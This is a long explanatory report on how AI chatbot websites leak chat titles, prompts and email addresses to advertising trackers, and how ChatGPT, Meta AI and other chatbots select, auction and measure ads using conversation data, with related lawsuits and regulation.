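The same few companies appeared on many of the sites. On the general chatbots, each prompt led to an average of 540 requests, 118 of them to trackers. Google received more than 40 per cent of that tracker traffic, and Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta together received more than 70 per cent. Someone who switches between these chatbots may therefore still be sending data to the same advertising companies.

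Accounts registered with Gmail addresses had more leaks on most sites, and the difference was at least 12-fold at ChatGPT, Kimi, Manus and ZenoChat. The researchers ran only one session for each type of account, so the result needs replication before anyone uses it to choose an email provider.

### Health, legal and education chatbots

Specialised sites, such as those built for medical or legal questions, made fewer requests per prompt than general ones but sent a larger share of them to trackers, 40 per cent compared with 22 per cent. People may expect more care from such sites. Eight of the 17 specialised sites leaked titles, and five leaked exact prompts. All eight also sent out the user's email address, and at seven of them a single company received both it and the title.

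AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the chat title and the user's email in the same request to Meta and to ByteDance. One of the test prompts for legal sites asked about immigration status, and the researchers found prompts on that subject among the leaked text.

The health results are more mixed. Bekos and colleagues report that trackers received the exact words "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately". But they list only one of the seven health services, iAsk's companion mode, as leaking, and it sent the email address unhashed. The health sites also made the fewest requests to trackers, and only 3 per cent of those requests carried a title, prompt or email, compared with 9 per cent on legal sites and 24 per cent on education sites. A specialised site can be better or worse than a general one, and its subject alone is a poor guide. In the education group, for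 example, SciSpace alone accounted for about 80 per cent of the leaking requests.

### How far the results can be trusted

The researchers recorded the requests, which is strong evidence that these sites sent the data but weaker evidence of what they do today. Jazlan and colleagues held one normal chat per site. Bekos and colleagues did more on each site, but the reviewers who accepted their paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy still raised concerns about the small number of sessions.

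Both groups tested only websites, and phone apps may contain different trackers. Bekos and colleagues used free accounts, connected from the eastern United States and agreed to tracking whenever a site asked. A visitor in Europe who refuses might load fewer trackers. Jazlan and colleagues used Chrome, which at the time lacked the tracking protection built into Safari and Firefox. According to Bekos and colleagues, blocking the tracking scripts would have prevented the leaks they saw.

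The two studies disagree about some sites. SeaArt sent conversation text to Clarity in April but is not on the May list of leaking sites. DeepSeek sent out only a chat identifier in April, but trackers on its site received chat titles in May. The sites may have changed between the tests, or the studies' different methods may have detected different data. Bekos and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that had been collecting chat titles while their study was under way.

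None of these measurements shows what Google, Meta or the other recipients did with the data. They may have discarded some of it, filtered out sensitive titles, or used the titles for advertising. ndurner points out that the IMDEA researchers conceded they had no evidence of trackers reading conversations.

### Why trackers collect chat titles

The companies that run chat sites may not have intended to share conversations. Trackers collect page titles and addresses, which on most websites describe what the company has published, such as "Men's Running Shoes". Chat sites usually give each conversation its own page, and software writes the page title, often by summarizing the user's first question. The tracker then collects a title such as "Help with anxiety medication" as it would any other page title.

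Bekos and colleagues tested nine of the leaking general chatbots in a modified Chromium browser that recorded which script collected which part of the page and what the user had just done. At six, trackers received the title or prompt soon after the user sent the question. At the other three, the tracker ran before the title appeared, so nothing leaked until the user returned to an earlier chat and the site reported a new page view. All nine leaked at that point, which is why the test includes clicking back to the first chat. On Writesonic, deleting a conversation also sent its title to Google Analytics.

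Meta's and Google's trackers use different code to find the page title, but both send it unless the site prevents this. In captured network traffic, Google Analytics requests often include the title in a field named `dt`, and Meta's tracker puts the page address in a field named `dl`.

You.com put the user's whole question into the page address, as search engines do, so every tracker that collected the address received the exact prompt. Google received an average of 92 requests containing the prompt for each question the researchers asked.

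Providers can fix these leaks without giving up analytics. A site could show the summary in its own list of chats and give the browser tab a neutral title such as "Chat". It could also remove chat identifiers from the addresses it reports. TheLawGPT, a legal chatbot, changed its tracker's settings after Bekos and colleagues notified it.

### Session recording, maps and support windows

Session recording collects much more than a title. A company installs a service such as Microsoft Clarity to see where visitors hesitate or give up. The service copies clicks, scrolling and the text on the page so that staff can replay the visit, and on a chat site that text includes the conversation.

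In Jazlan and colleagues' test, Clarity received the full prompt and parts of the answers from Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn. The text from ChatOn included a sentence naming pharmacies that sell pregnancy tests. Clarity could also receive the user's name and email if the site displayed them, for example in a greeting. Bekos and colleagues found that on ZenoChat and Writesonic, Clarity took the prompt text from the input box before the site had created a title.

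A privacy policy is a weak substitute for the traffic test. The policies of all three sites that sent text to Clarity in April named some recipients of data but not Clarity. Jazlan and colleagues read 20 policies and found that eight named none of the third parties they had seen in the traffic. Several sites in the May study stated that they did not sell or share data for targeted advertising, although advertising trackers on their pages were collecting chat titles.

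Some leaks come from visible features. When Genspark answered the pregnancy test question with a map, it included the whole prompt in the URL it used to request the map from Google. Google could then link the question to an account if the user had signed in to Google in that browser. Genspark could have worked out the location on its own servers and sent Google only the coordinates.

Customer support windows can also send data before anyone opens them. Claude and Mistral included one from Intercom, a support software company, which received the user's email, name and account number as soon as the chat page loaded. In April, Intercom also received a keyword from the prompt through Claude's page title. Bekos and colleagues did not find Claude sending titles or prompts to trackers in May.

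Intercom sells support software, not advertising, so a user has less reason to expect data sent there to affect the ads they see than data sent to Meta or Google. But Intercom still holds a record that could leak or become evidence in a lawsuit. Anthropic's privacy policy for Claude named a broad set of third parties and described the data they receive, so a user could at least learn about the sharing.

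### Browser extensions that collect chats

A browser extension is a small program that a person installs, for example to block ads or check spelling. Many extensions have permission to read every page the person opens. A site's operator can remove its own trackers but has little control over an extension on a user's computer.

In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension that promised privacy, was collecting conversations from ten AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its publisher's other extensions contained the same code, and together they had more than eight million users. The code captured both prompts and answers, whether or not the VPN was on, and the publisher shared the data with an affiliated company that sells information about web browsing.

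In a 2025 paper, Yash Vekaria, who also worked on the April chatbot study, and colleagues examined nine browser extensions that offer AI assistance. They found that some shared prompts, web page content and identifiers with trackers, and that some could collect what a person typed into forms on other sites.

The traffic test uses a profile with no extensions, so it shows what the site does but not what extensions do in the user's everyday browser. The Network panel may also miss requests that an extension sends from its own background process. It is safer to use a separate profile with no extensions for sensitive chats, and to remove any extension that can read data on all websites unless it needs that access to work.

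A browser made by an AI company raises a similar problem. On 27 November 2026, two Californians sued Perplexity over its Comet browser. Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026) reports their allegation that extensions built into Comet sent Perplexity the full address of each page they visited, along with device and visitor identifiers, even after they had turned off the browser's access to their history. Page addresses often contain search terms. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) also covers the case. No court has tested the claims.

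### When the chatbot's owner sells ads

Three chatbots in the April study, Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, contacted no third parties. This is weak reassurance about Gemini and Meta AI, because the researchers did not count a company as a third party on its own site.

Gemini put words from the prompt into its page title and sent that title to Google Analytics. If another company's chatbot had done the same, it would have counted as a leak to Google. The study's count of 15 chatbots that exposed chat addresses or identifiers seems to include Gemini, although Google owns it.

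Google and Meta receive every word of conversations with their own chatbots, so they don't need a tracker to obtain them. Other chatbots may send Meta a title of a few words, but Meta AI sends it the whole conversation. Whether Google or Meta then uses a chat to choose ads depends on the company's rules and the user's settings, which a traffic capture doesn't show. The same limit applies to Microsoft's Copilot, which sent Clarity data through its own web address. The researchers found only message identifiers in that data and no readable text.

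Duck.ai belongs to DuckDuckGo, whose search engine also shows ads. Duck.ai removes the user's IP address before passing prompts to other companies' models, and Jazlan and colleagues describe it as not tracking its users. Their traffic test gave the same result for Duck.ai and Meta AI, so captured traffic alone could not distinguish a service designed to collect little data about its users from one owned by a company that profits from detailed profiles. To tell them apart, a user has to know what business the operator is in.

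### The providers' replies and the lawsuits

Bekos and colleagues told the remaining companies what they had found. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace passed the findings to the relevant staff, and Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged the message. Only TheLawGPT reported a fix. The researchers mention no reply from the others.

In March 2026, a user sued Perplexity in San Francisco, alleging that trackers gave Meta and Google full access to conversations as soon as people logged in, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026). The plaintiff later dropped the case, according to Futurism's *Privacy Who?*. Perplexity appears to have removed one of its Meta trackers in April, according to ndurner. Neither the April nor the May study found trackers on Perplexity's site receiving conversation content, though in April Perplexity sent a hashed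 email to a marketing analytics company.

Two similar cases against OpenAI followed in May. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) covers the first, filed by Saje Lim. A newsletter, p4sc4l's *When a user communicated with ChatGPT*, reports that a complaint, which seems to be Lim's, was withdrawn without a ruling on whether its claims were true.

Amargo Couture filed the second lawsuit on 13 May. In her *Class Action Complaint* (2026), she seeks to represent everyone in the United States who has entered queries at ChatGPT.com. She alleges that OpenAI sent users' conversation topics, email addresses and identifiers to Meta and Google, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims*. The May measurements partly support this. Bekos and colleagues found that Meta received conversation titles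 and Google received email addresses, but they did not find that either company received both. Couture also says she used the same browser for ChatGPT, Facebook and Google, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google*. That could have let Meta and Google identify her through their own cookies.

OpenAI's main defence is that Couture consented by accepting terms and a privacy policy stating that information about people's use of ChatGPT, "including their prompts, may be disclosed to third parties", as quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). A motion to dismiss argues that a case should fail even if the plaintiff's facts are right, so this defence does not admit that OpenAI sent the data. Couture rewrote her complaint to quote OpenAI's own publications, including one that calls ChatGPT a "healthcare ally". OpenAI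 replied that its policy makes no exception for health or budgeting questions, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026). The judge tentatively set a hearing for 2 November, and no report of a ruling had appeared by early December.

Recent rulings in related cases have been mixed. In June, a federal judge in California let a wiretap claim proceed against the online pharmacy Express Scripts over its use of Meta's tracker, according to Bloomberg Law's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Partly Denies Online Pharmacy's Motion To Dismiss Wiretap, CIPA Claims* (2026) describes what appears to be the same decision, in which the judge rejected consent as grounds for dismissing the wiretap claims that concerned health information. In August, another judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens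 did not draw enough attention to its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. That ruling was about where the case should be heard, but the same weakness could undermine a claim that users had agreed to a privacy policy.

Meta faces a large case over its trackers on healthcare providers' websites. In November, a federal judge certified four classes of Facebook users, allowing them to pursue their claims as groups, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*. But in October, a judge dismissed a suit over the tracker on the website of California's motor vehicle department because the plaintiffs had not shown that Meta received any personal or embarrassing information, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*. Chatbot users would have a stronger argument on that point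 if they could produce a captured request containing the title of a conversation about their health.

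## How chatbots choose and measure ads

Trackers pass pieces of a conversation to outside companies, but a company that sells ads in its own chatbot can use the whole conversation without sharing it. Meta began using chats with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose ads in December 2025. OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT two months later, and Google sells ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. ChatGPT is the easiest to examine because OpenAI publishes detailed instructions for advertisers and a help page for users.

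### Who sees ads in ChatGPT

ChatGPT shows ads to adults on the Free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* lists Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts as ad-free. More than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's users don't pay, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*, so most can expect ads wherever OpenAI sells them.

OpenAI shows no ads to accounts that it believes belong to people under 18. It relies on the age a user gives and on a prediction based on how long the account has existed, the usual hours of use and the general topics the person discusses. OpenAI therefore analyzes chats to some extent before it considers showing an ad. Zaman and Garimella found that age is hard to guess from chat text. OpenAI has more signals than that, but some teenagers probably still see ads.

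OpenAI's first test of ads in ChatGPT excluded logged-out users, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By early May, US advertisers could reach them too, Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported. OpenAI now requires ads in logged-out sessions to suit all ages, presumably because it has no account from which to estimate the user's age.

The table gives the main steps in 2026, from OpenAI's announcements and the chronologies in PPC Land.

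| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 February | The US test begins for logged-in adults on Free and Go |
| 26 March | OpenAI announces tests in Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
| 5 May | US businesses can buy ads directly, pay by the click and measure sales |
| 14 May | Some advertisers gain the use of custom audiences |
| 6 June | Ads start in the United Kingdom |
| 17 August | Ads now run in nine countries, and OpenAI's tracker starts collecting form data by default on sites that already use it |
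| 24 August | Ads start in 31 more European countries, without personalisation |
| 29 to 31 August | Ads start in India, and OpenAI opens direct sales in the Middle East and North Africa |
| 21 October | Another 26 countries bring the total to 89 |

The cost of starting to advertise on ChatGPT fell quickly. At launch, advertisers paid $60 per thousand views and had to commit at least $200,000, according to PPC Land. OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by October. People in a country may not see many ads straight after a launch there. The research company Adthena checked 169,560 ChatGPT results in the United Kingdom in June and found no ads, PPC Land reported.

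### From a question to an ad

Suppose a woman on ChatGPT's Free plan has personalised ads switched on and asks it to compare tents for a family of five. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises how OpenAI finds an ad for her.

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. It uses them to look up ads that might fit.
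2. A language model that OpenAI has trained for the task processes the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Filters remove ads that break policy or targeting rules, duplicates, and ads from campaigns that have spent their budgets.
4. An auction determines which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. A last check drops any ad that looks inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

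OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* explains that advertisers can also guide ad matching by writing "context hints", descriptions of the conversations in which their product might be relevant. A tent maker might describe people planning a first camping trip with children. The hints don't work like exact keywords, and they don't guarantee that the ad will appear in any particular conversation.

Even with personalisation off, the current chat and the user's general location and language can affect which ad is chosen. When personalisation is on, OpenAI can also use past chats, memories and the ads the person has hidden or clicked. If the woman asked last month about travelling with a toddler, that conversation could make an ad for a family tent more likely to be chosen than one for a mountaineering tent. OpenAI may also use information from advertisers, such as her purchases from them, according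 to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026).

OpenAI describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price", but it does not publish the weights. It suggests that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. A simplified example can use the rule from the Instagram auction described earlier, which values an ad at the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. If a camping shop bids $4 and its ad has a 1 per cent chance of a click, the ad is worth 4 cents. If a tent maker bids $3 and its ad has a 2 per cent chance, that ad is worth 6 cents. The tent maker wins and pays $2 a click, just enough to match the shop's 4 cents.

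Now suppose the woman once bought a stove from the camping shop, and the shop has uploaded its customers' email addresses to OpenAI and told it to double the shop's bid for them. The bid becomes $8 and the ad is worth 8 cents, so the shop wins and pays $6 a click. The conversation is the same, but she sees a different ad because the shop kept her email address.

OpenAI runs this auction itself. Its head of monetisation, Asad Awan, told AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* that partners bring advertisers' budgets, while OpenAI decides which ad to show and does not share the conversation. In November 2026 OpenAI signed deals with two ad technology companies, Magnite and PubMatic, to fill unused ad space. Their customers set budgets and bids through those companies' software, but OpenAI still controls delivery, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With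 Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Running the auction in-house is a privacy advantage over open ad exchanges, which send visitors' data to many bidders.

### Where ads appear and which topics they avoid

The ad normally appears below ChatGPT's answer, with a label. In October OpenAI also began testing multi-image ads, which appear while ChatGPT generates a picture and disappear when the picture is ready. By 30 October it had opened multi-image ads to all advertisers and introduced a wider standard format, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* (Schwartz, 2026).

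Clicking an ad can also start another conversation. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, chatbots that a business sponsors and that people can talk to after clicking its ad. OpenAI introduced them in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. According to OpenAI's help page, when people message an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only those messages. But someone who has just explained a problem to ChatGPT may well repeat it to the sponsored agent.

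OpenAI does not allow ads near personal health, mental health, politics or other sensitive topics, and it accepts no political advertising. The wording on health has narrowed a little, from "sensitive or regulated topics like health" in February to "personal health" on the current help page. Some health and financial companies can now advertise if they meet extra conditions.

This line is hard to draw in practice. OpenAI has promoted WeightWatchers as a success story, with a cost per new customer 15.3 per cent below WeightWatchers' average for paid search, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). A person asking for low-calorie dinners might reasonably see a WeightWatchers ad, but a person with an eating disorder might ask for the same recipes. OpenAI's help pages give no figure for how often the filter gets such cases wrong.

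Keeping ads out of health chats also requires software to identify which chats are about health, so those chats are analyzed even though no ad appears. The help page rules out ads beside a sensitive conversation, but it contains no equally clear promise that the conversation won't influence ads in later chats on other topics. For that reason, someone who has discussed a pregnancy with ChatGPT may want to turn off the use of past chats.

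Matching is also less precise than the system's description might suggest. In August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that ChatGPT was placing ads in conversations with little connection to the product. People clicked at a reasonable rate, but results after the click were disappointing. A bad match wastes the advertiser's money, but OpenAI may have used just as much of the conversation to make it.

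### How OpenAI learns about a purchase

The woman clicks the tent maker's ad and buys the tent two days later. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* and its developer guide, *JavaScript Pixel*, explain how OpenAI links the sale to her click.

1. ChatGPT adds a click reference, `oppref`, to the end of the link, so that the address looks something like `shop.com?oppref=gAAAAAb123`.
2. The shop's website contains the OpenAI Pixel, a tracker similar to Meta's. The pixel copies the reference into a cookie named `__oppref`. Because this is a first-party cookie, which belongs to the shop's own site, a browser that blocks only third-party cookies will accept it.
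3. When she pays, the pixel sends OpenAI an event called `order_created` with the reference. It can include the price and a description of what she bought.
4. OpenAI matches the reference to her click and adds the sale to the totals in the advertiser's report.

The cookie lets OpenAI count a purchase made after the first visit. OpenAI's developer guide does not state the cookie's lifetime. Thirty days is common for this kind of tracking, but Safari limits cookies set by a script to seven days, so the lifetime may depend on the browser.

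If she clicked on her phone and bought the tent on her laptop, the cookie can't link the two, but OpenAI can use her email address instead. A feature called automatic advanced matching detects details that customers type into forms on the shop's site, hashes them in the browser and sends them to OpenAI with the purchase data. As with Meta's tracker, hashing does little to hide her identity from a company that already has her email address. OpenAI made this feature the default for new pixels and switched it on for existing ones on 17 August, unless the site's owner opted out.

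The matching feature also suggests that OpenAI may receive reports about people who have never clicked a ChatGPT ad. OpenAI advises sites to install the pixel on all relevant pages, and the pixel's script runs for visitors in general. A site can hold back reports until a visitor agrees, but by default the pixel treats visitors as having consented unless it finds a stored refusal.

Advertisers can also report purchases directly from their own servers through OpenAI's *Conversions API*. These reports can include a hashed email address, an IP address, the browser type and the value of a second cookie, `__obref`. The API also accepts reports from phone calls and physical shops, so if the woman gives her email address at the till, the shop could report a tent she bought in person. The browser test described earlier can detect the pixel but not these reports.

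PPC Land reported that OpenAI also began accepting hashed phone numbers and names at the end of August, although both developer guides still tell advertisers not to send phone number hashes. OpenAI also estimates some sales that it cannot link to a click, so the conversion totals may include people it never identified.

The advertiser gets totals for views, clicks, spending and sales, while OpenAI gets a record of a purchase that it may be able to link to an account. Unless the advertiser marks an event as opted out, OpenAI can also use that event for "future user-level personalization", which means choosing later ads for the same person. Most of the new personal data therefore goes from shops to OpenAI.

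### Reaching people through a list

Custom audiences work much as they do on Facebook, and advertisers can build them from email addresses, phone numbers or Google advertising IDs. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, the advertiser can then show ads only to people on the list, exclude them, or multiply its bid for them by 0.1 to 10. OpenAI usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours, but the matched audience remains available for campaigns.

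Advertisers can target a list of people or adjust bids for it only if at least 25,000 of those people match ChatGPT users, and OpenAI recommends 100,000. Until the end of August, this minimum also applied to lists used to exclude people, but advertisers can now exclude smaller groups, such as a few thousand recent customers. PPC Land notes that excluding a small group does not focus ads on anyone.

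The minimum exists because even summary reports can reveal private information about an individual. In 2010 the computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova showed this on Facebook. She narrowed an ad's audience until only one known person could fit it, then ran otherwise identical ads that each targeted a different value of one private trait, such as age. The report for the ad with the right value counted a view, so the advertiser learned the trait without Facebook naming anyone.

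An advertiser might try to get around OpenAI's minimum audience size by targeting a list of 25,000 people and excluding all but one of them. OpenAI blocks this by requiring at least 25,000 people to remain after exclusions.

In October, Cox (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, that advertisers, or "anyone with 5 minutes on their hands", could use people's contact details to place ads in their ChatGPT sessions. Cox tested the system by making an ad but did not upload anyone's data. He acknowledges that the practice is normal in advertising, but doubts that many ChatGPT users realise they might see an ad because someone uploaded their phone number.

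The minimum makes it difficult for a stalker to reach one chosen person, but it does much less to protect members of a large group. A list as large as the one the counselling service BetterHelp sent to Facebook would probably meet OpenAI's minimum easily, although OpenAI has rules on what data advertisers may upload. Anyone who clicked an ad shown only to that list would confirm that they had sought counselling.

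OpenAI tells advertisers to avoid custom audiences in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland while personalised ads are unavailable there. This suggests that custom audiences work only for people with personalisation on, though OpenAI does not confirm this on its help page for users.

### OpenAI's ads on other sites

OpenAI also buys ads for its own products on platforms such as Instagram and shares user data to do so. In an email dated 30 April 2026, it told people that it now shared limited data with advertising partners. According to The Decoder, WIRED found the setting for this sharing already switched on in two free accounts but not in paid ones. The Keyword reported that the US privacy policy changed the same day to cover this sharing and the purchase data OpenAI receives from advertisers.

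The partners can receive a cookie ID, an IP address and a hashed email address or phone number, along with information such as whether the person has signed up for the free plan. OpenAI says this helps it target ads, such as showing free users an ad for Pro. A platform that matches the hash learns that one of its own users has a ChatGPT account. Users can turn off the sharing under Settings > Data Controls > Marketing Privacy. Someone who isn't logged in has to opt out in each browser.

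OpenAI says it does not share conversations with these partners. Bekos and colleagues saw chat titles going to Meta in May, which conflicts with that statement, but it may be accurate now that ChatGPT has removed the tracker responsible.

### What "private from advertisers" covers

According to OpenAI's help page, the current chat always helps determine which ad ChatGPT shows, and past chats can too. OpenAI repeatedly states that advertisers do not see chats, but people can easily mistake this for a claim that OpenAI does not use chats for advertising.

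In *ChatGPT-Werbung*, a German analysis of the European privacy policy, Cornelißen (2026) criticises news reports that OpenAI leaves chat histories out of ad selection. That is true only of the generic ads shown to people who have not agreed to personalisation.

OpenAI runs the matching itself, so the claim that advertisers do not see chats is plausible. But an advertiser can still learn something about a conversation when a person clicks an ad. A recruitment site could write one ad with a targeting hint about people who have just lost their jobs and another about people seeking promotion, and put a different tracking tag in each link. When a visitor fills in a form, the site can store the person's name with the tag. Because OpenAI's matching is loose, the site would sometimes be wrong about what the visitor had discussed, but it would still have a new guess about a named person.

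The settings differ in how much they remove. OpenAI keeps its controls for ads separate from the Marketing Privacy control.

| Setting | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Personalise ads: off | Other chats, ad history and inferred topics as ways of choosing ads | Ads that match the current chat, general location and language |
| Past chats and memory: off | Older chats and saved memories as ways of choosing ads | Ads that can reflect the current chat and earlier responses to ads |
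| Delete ads data | Stored ad history and topics, within about 30 days | The chats themselves, and any ads data that builds up later |
| Ads-free Free plan | All ads | Stored chats, with fewer messages and less access to tools such as image generation |
| Plus or Pro | All ads | Stored chats |
| Temporary chat | Ads in that chat, and the use of memory | A copy that OpenAI normally deletes within 30 days |
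| Marketing Privacy: off | Sharing of identifiers to promote OpenAI on other sites | Ads inside ChatGPT |

Go subscribers may see ads, and they can't choose the ad-free option on the Free plan without giving up their subscription. None of the advertising settings stops OpenAI from storing ordinary chats.

Saved memories may still have a small effect on ChatGPT's ads after a user stops ads from using them directly. With personalisation on, OpenAI counts ChatGPT's personalised answers as part of the current chat when it chooses ads. If an answer uses a saved memory, such as the fact that the user has twins, that fact could affect the next ad. Turning off personalisation altogether is safer for anyone who uses the memory feature.

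### Meta, Google and the other chatbots

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used what people type or say to Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see hiking groups and ads for boots. Meta uses chats with Meta AI in WhatsApp this way only if the person has linked WhatsApp to their other Meta accounts. Meta left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea when it introduced the change.

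People elsewhere can adjust their ad preferences, but no setting stops Meta from using these chats, so the only sure way to prevent it is not to use Meta AI. The ads also appear later and in a different app, so users may not connect them with the conversation. ChatGPT shows the ad below the answer that prompted it.

Meta's policy is stricter than OpenAI's in one respect. Meta has promised not to use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, race or trade union membership to choose ads. On its help page, OpenAI promises only to keep ads away from sensitive chats. Both promises depend on software that recognises the topic correctly, and outsiders can't easily check whether either is kept.

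Google began testing ads in AI Mode in 2025, after introducing them in AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. It can match AI Mode ads to the whole exchange rather than to a single query. People who have turned off personalised ads in their Google account still see ads that match the conversation, as in ordinary search. Google has said it does not use the content of Gmail, Photos or Drive to choose ads. In January 2026 it said it had no plans to put ads in the Gemini app, which is a separate product. The Decoder reported that spring that Google's ads in AI products were still limited to search.

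Microsoft has shown ads in its chatbot since 2023, when it was called Bing Chat. The chatbot, now called Copilot, places them below the answer with a short text connecting the ad to the conversation. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear among the suggestions of xAI's chatbot, Grok.

Perplexity began testing sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024, but it stopped accepting new advertisers the following year and moved to phase out ads in early 2026. Its executives worried that ads would make people doubt the answers.

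In February 2026, days before ChatGPT first showed ads, Anthropic promised that Claude would stay ad-free, with no sponsored links beside chats and no product placements that users didn't ask for. Anthropic said it might change this policy and would explain its reasons if it did. Proton, the Swiss company behind Proton Mail, also promises no ads in its chatbot, Lumo. Such promises are more reliable when the company has another steady source of income, but neither can bind a future owner.

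### The rules that apply

Europe has the strictest rules on this kind of advertising. Under OpenAI's European policy, people on the Free and Go plans can consent to personalised ads, which may use past chats, or accept generic ads, which use the current chat, location, time of day and device type. They can also choose the free plan without ads, which has tighter limits.

OpenAI does not ask for consent to generic ads or ad measurement. It relies instead on "legitimate interests", a legal basis in European data protection law that lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's rights. Personalised ads had not started in the EU or Switzerland by October. Users there will have to opt in to them, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*.

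Consent is the safer legal basis for personalised ads in Europe. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled against Meta in a case about combining people's data from different services, finding that the need to fund a free service did not by itself justify personalised ads without consent. The ruling doesn't settle whether a company may use the current conversation to choose an ad, much as search engines have long used queries. But chats often contain health data, which European law generally requires explicit consent to use, so OpenAI has a legal as well as a commercial reason to keep ads out of health chats.

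Cornelißen noted at the end of August that no regulator or court had yet assessed OpenAI's reasoning. Complaints from the EU would normally go to the Irish Data Protection Commission, because OpenAI's Irish company is responsible for EU users' data.

Several US states give people the right to refuse targeted advertising. Many of these laws, including Virginia's and Colorado's, do not count ads based on activity on the company's own sites or on a person's current search as targeted advertising, so they may not cover ads that OpenAI chooses from a ChatGPT conversation. Some of the state laws do cover OpenAI's sharing of hashed emails with Instagram, as the company acknowledges, so it has to offer an opt-out.

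Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots prohibits their suppliers from using what a person types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself. The law covers chatbots that people could reasonably take for a source of therapy, so it probably does not apply to ordinary use of ChatGPT. Unlike most privacy laws, it restricts contextual advertising.

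### The case for ads and its critics

OpenAI defends ads mainly by arguing that they pay for free access. Running ChatGPT for more than a billion people a week is expensive, and most of them pay nothing. The Free plan makes the trade explicit by letting users choose between ads and lower limits. Those who see ads get more messages and tools such as image generation. The argument is weaker as a defence of personalisation, since ads chosen only from the current chat also bring in money, as they do in Europe.

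Critics doubt that OpenAI's current approach to ads will last. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, saw the launch as a repeat of Google's and Facebook's first steps into advertising, and summed up OpenAI's pledge as "we will lease it in aggregate and target you personally". Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in the week the test began, wrote in the New York Times that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears and beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that the company would face growing financial pressure to override them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ads a "last resort" in 2024.

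The first nine months partly support the critics. In February OpenAI gave advertisers only counts of views and clicks. By September they could target people by email address, collect form data by default and report purchases made in physical shops. OpenAI had warned from the start that it would add formats and ways of buying ads, and it has not changed its central promises to label ads, not to sell data and not to give advertisers access to chats. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" but did not publish the figures, so outsiders cannot judge the claim.

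OpenAI aims to earn $100 billion a year from ads by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). At the end of August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Spread over ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, the 2030 goal comes to about $83 per person per year. Meta, with two decades of practice and far more data about behaviour, earns about $69 a year per daily user. ChatGPT may gain many more users by 2030, which would lower the $83 figure. But OpenAI will probably also need more ads, better predictions or both, and better predictions usually come from using more personal data.

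OpenAI also argues that it keeps ads separate from answers. The ad software runs apart from the model that writes the answer, so a slow or broken ad service does not delay the reply. The model does not receive the ad unless the user chooses to ask ChatGPT about it. This is good evidence that an individual ad does not change the answer above it, but much weaker evidence that answers are free of commercial influence in general, because a company can change how its model responds without sending it any ads. The separation also goes only one way, since the ad system processes the conversation, including ChatGPT's replies, every time it looks for an ad.

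## Whether advertising can reach the answer itself

OpenAI's ad software runs separately from the model that writes ChatGPT's answers, but commercial interests can influence an answer without any ad software. A chatbot's operator can instruct the model to favour a sponsor, or a developer can train it to do so. Sellers can write web pages for chatbots to find. A model can also pick up a preference for a brand from ordinary training text, without anyone paying for it.

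The table shows which of these routes remain when someone downloads a model and runs it offline.

| Route | Who controls it | Needs a live service? | In an offline model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to favour a sponsor | The company running the chatbot | Yes, in practice | Possible only if the app or download contains them, and the user can usually read them |
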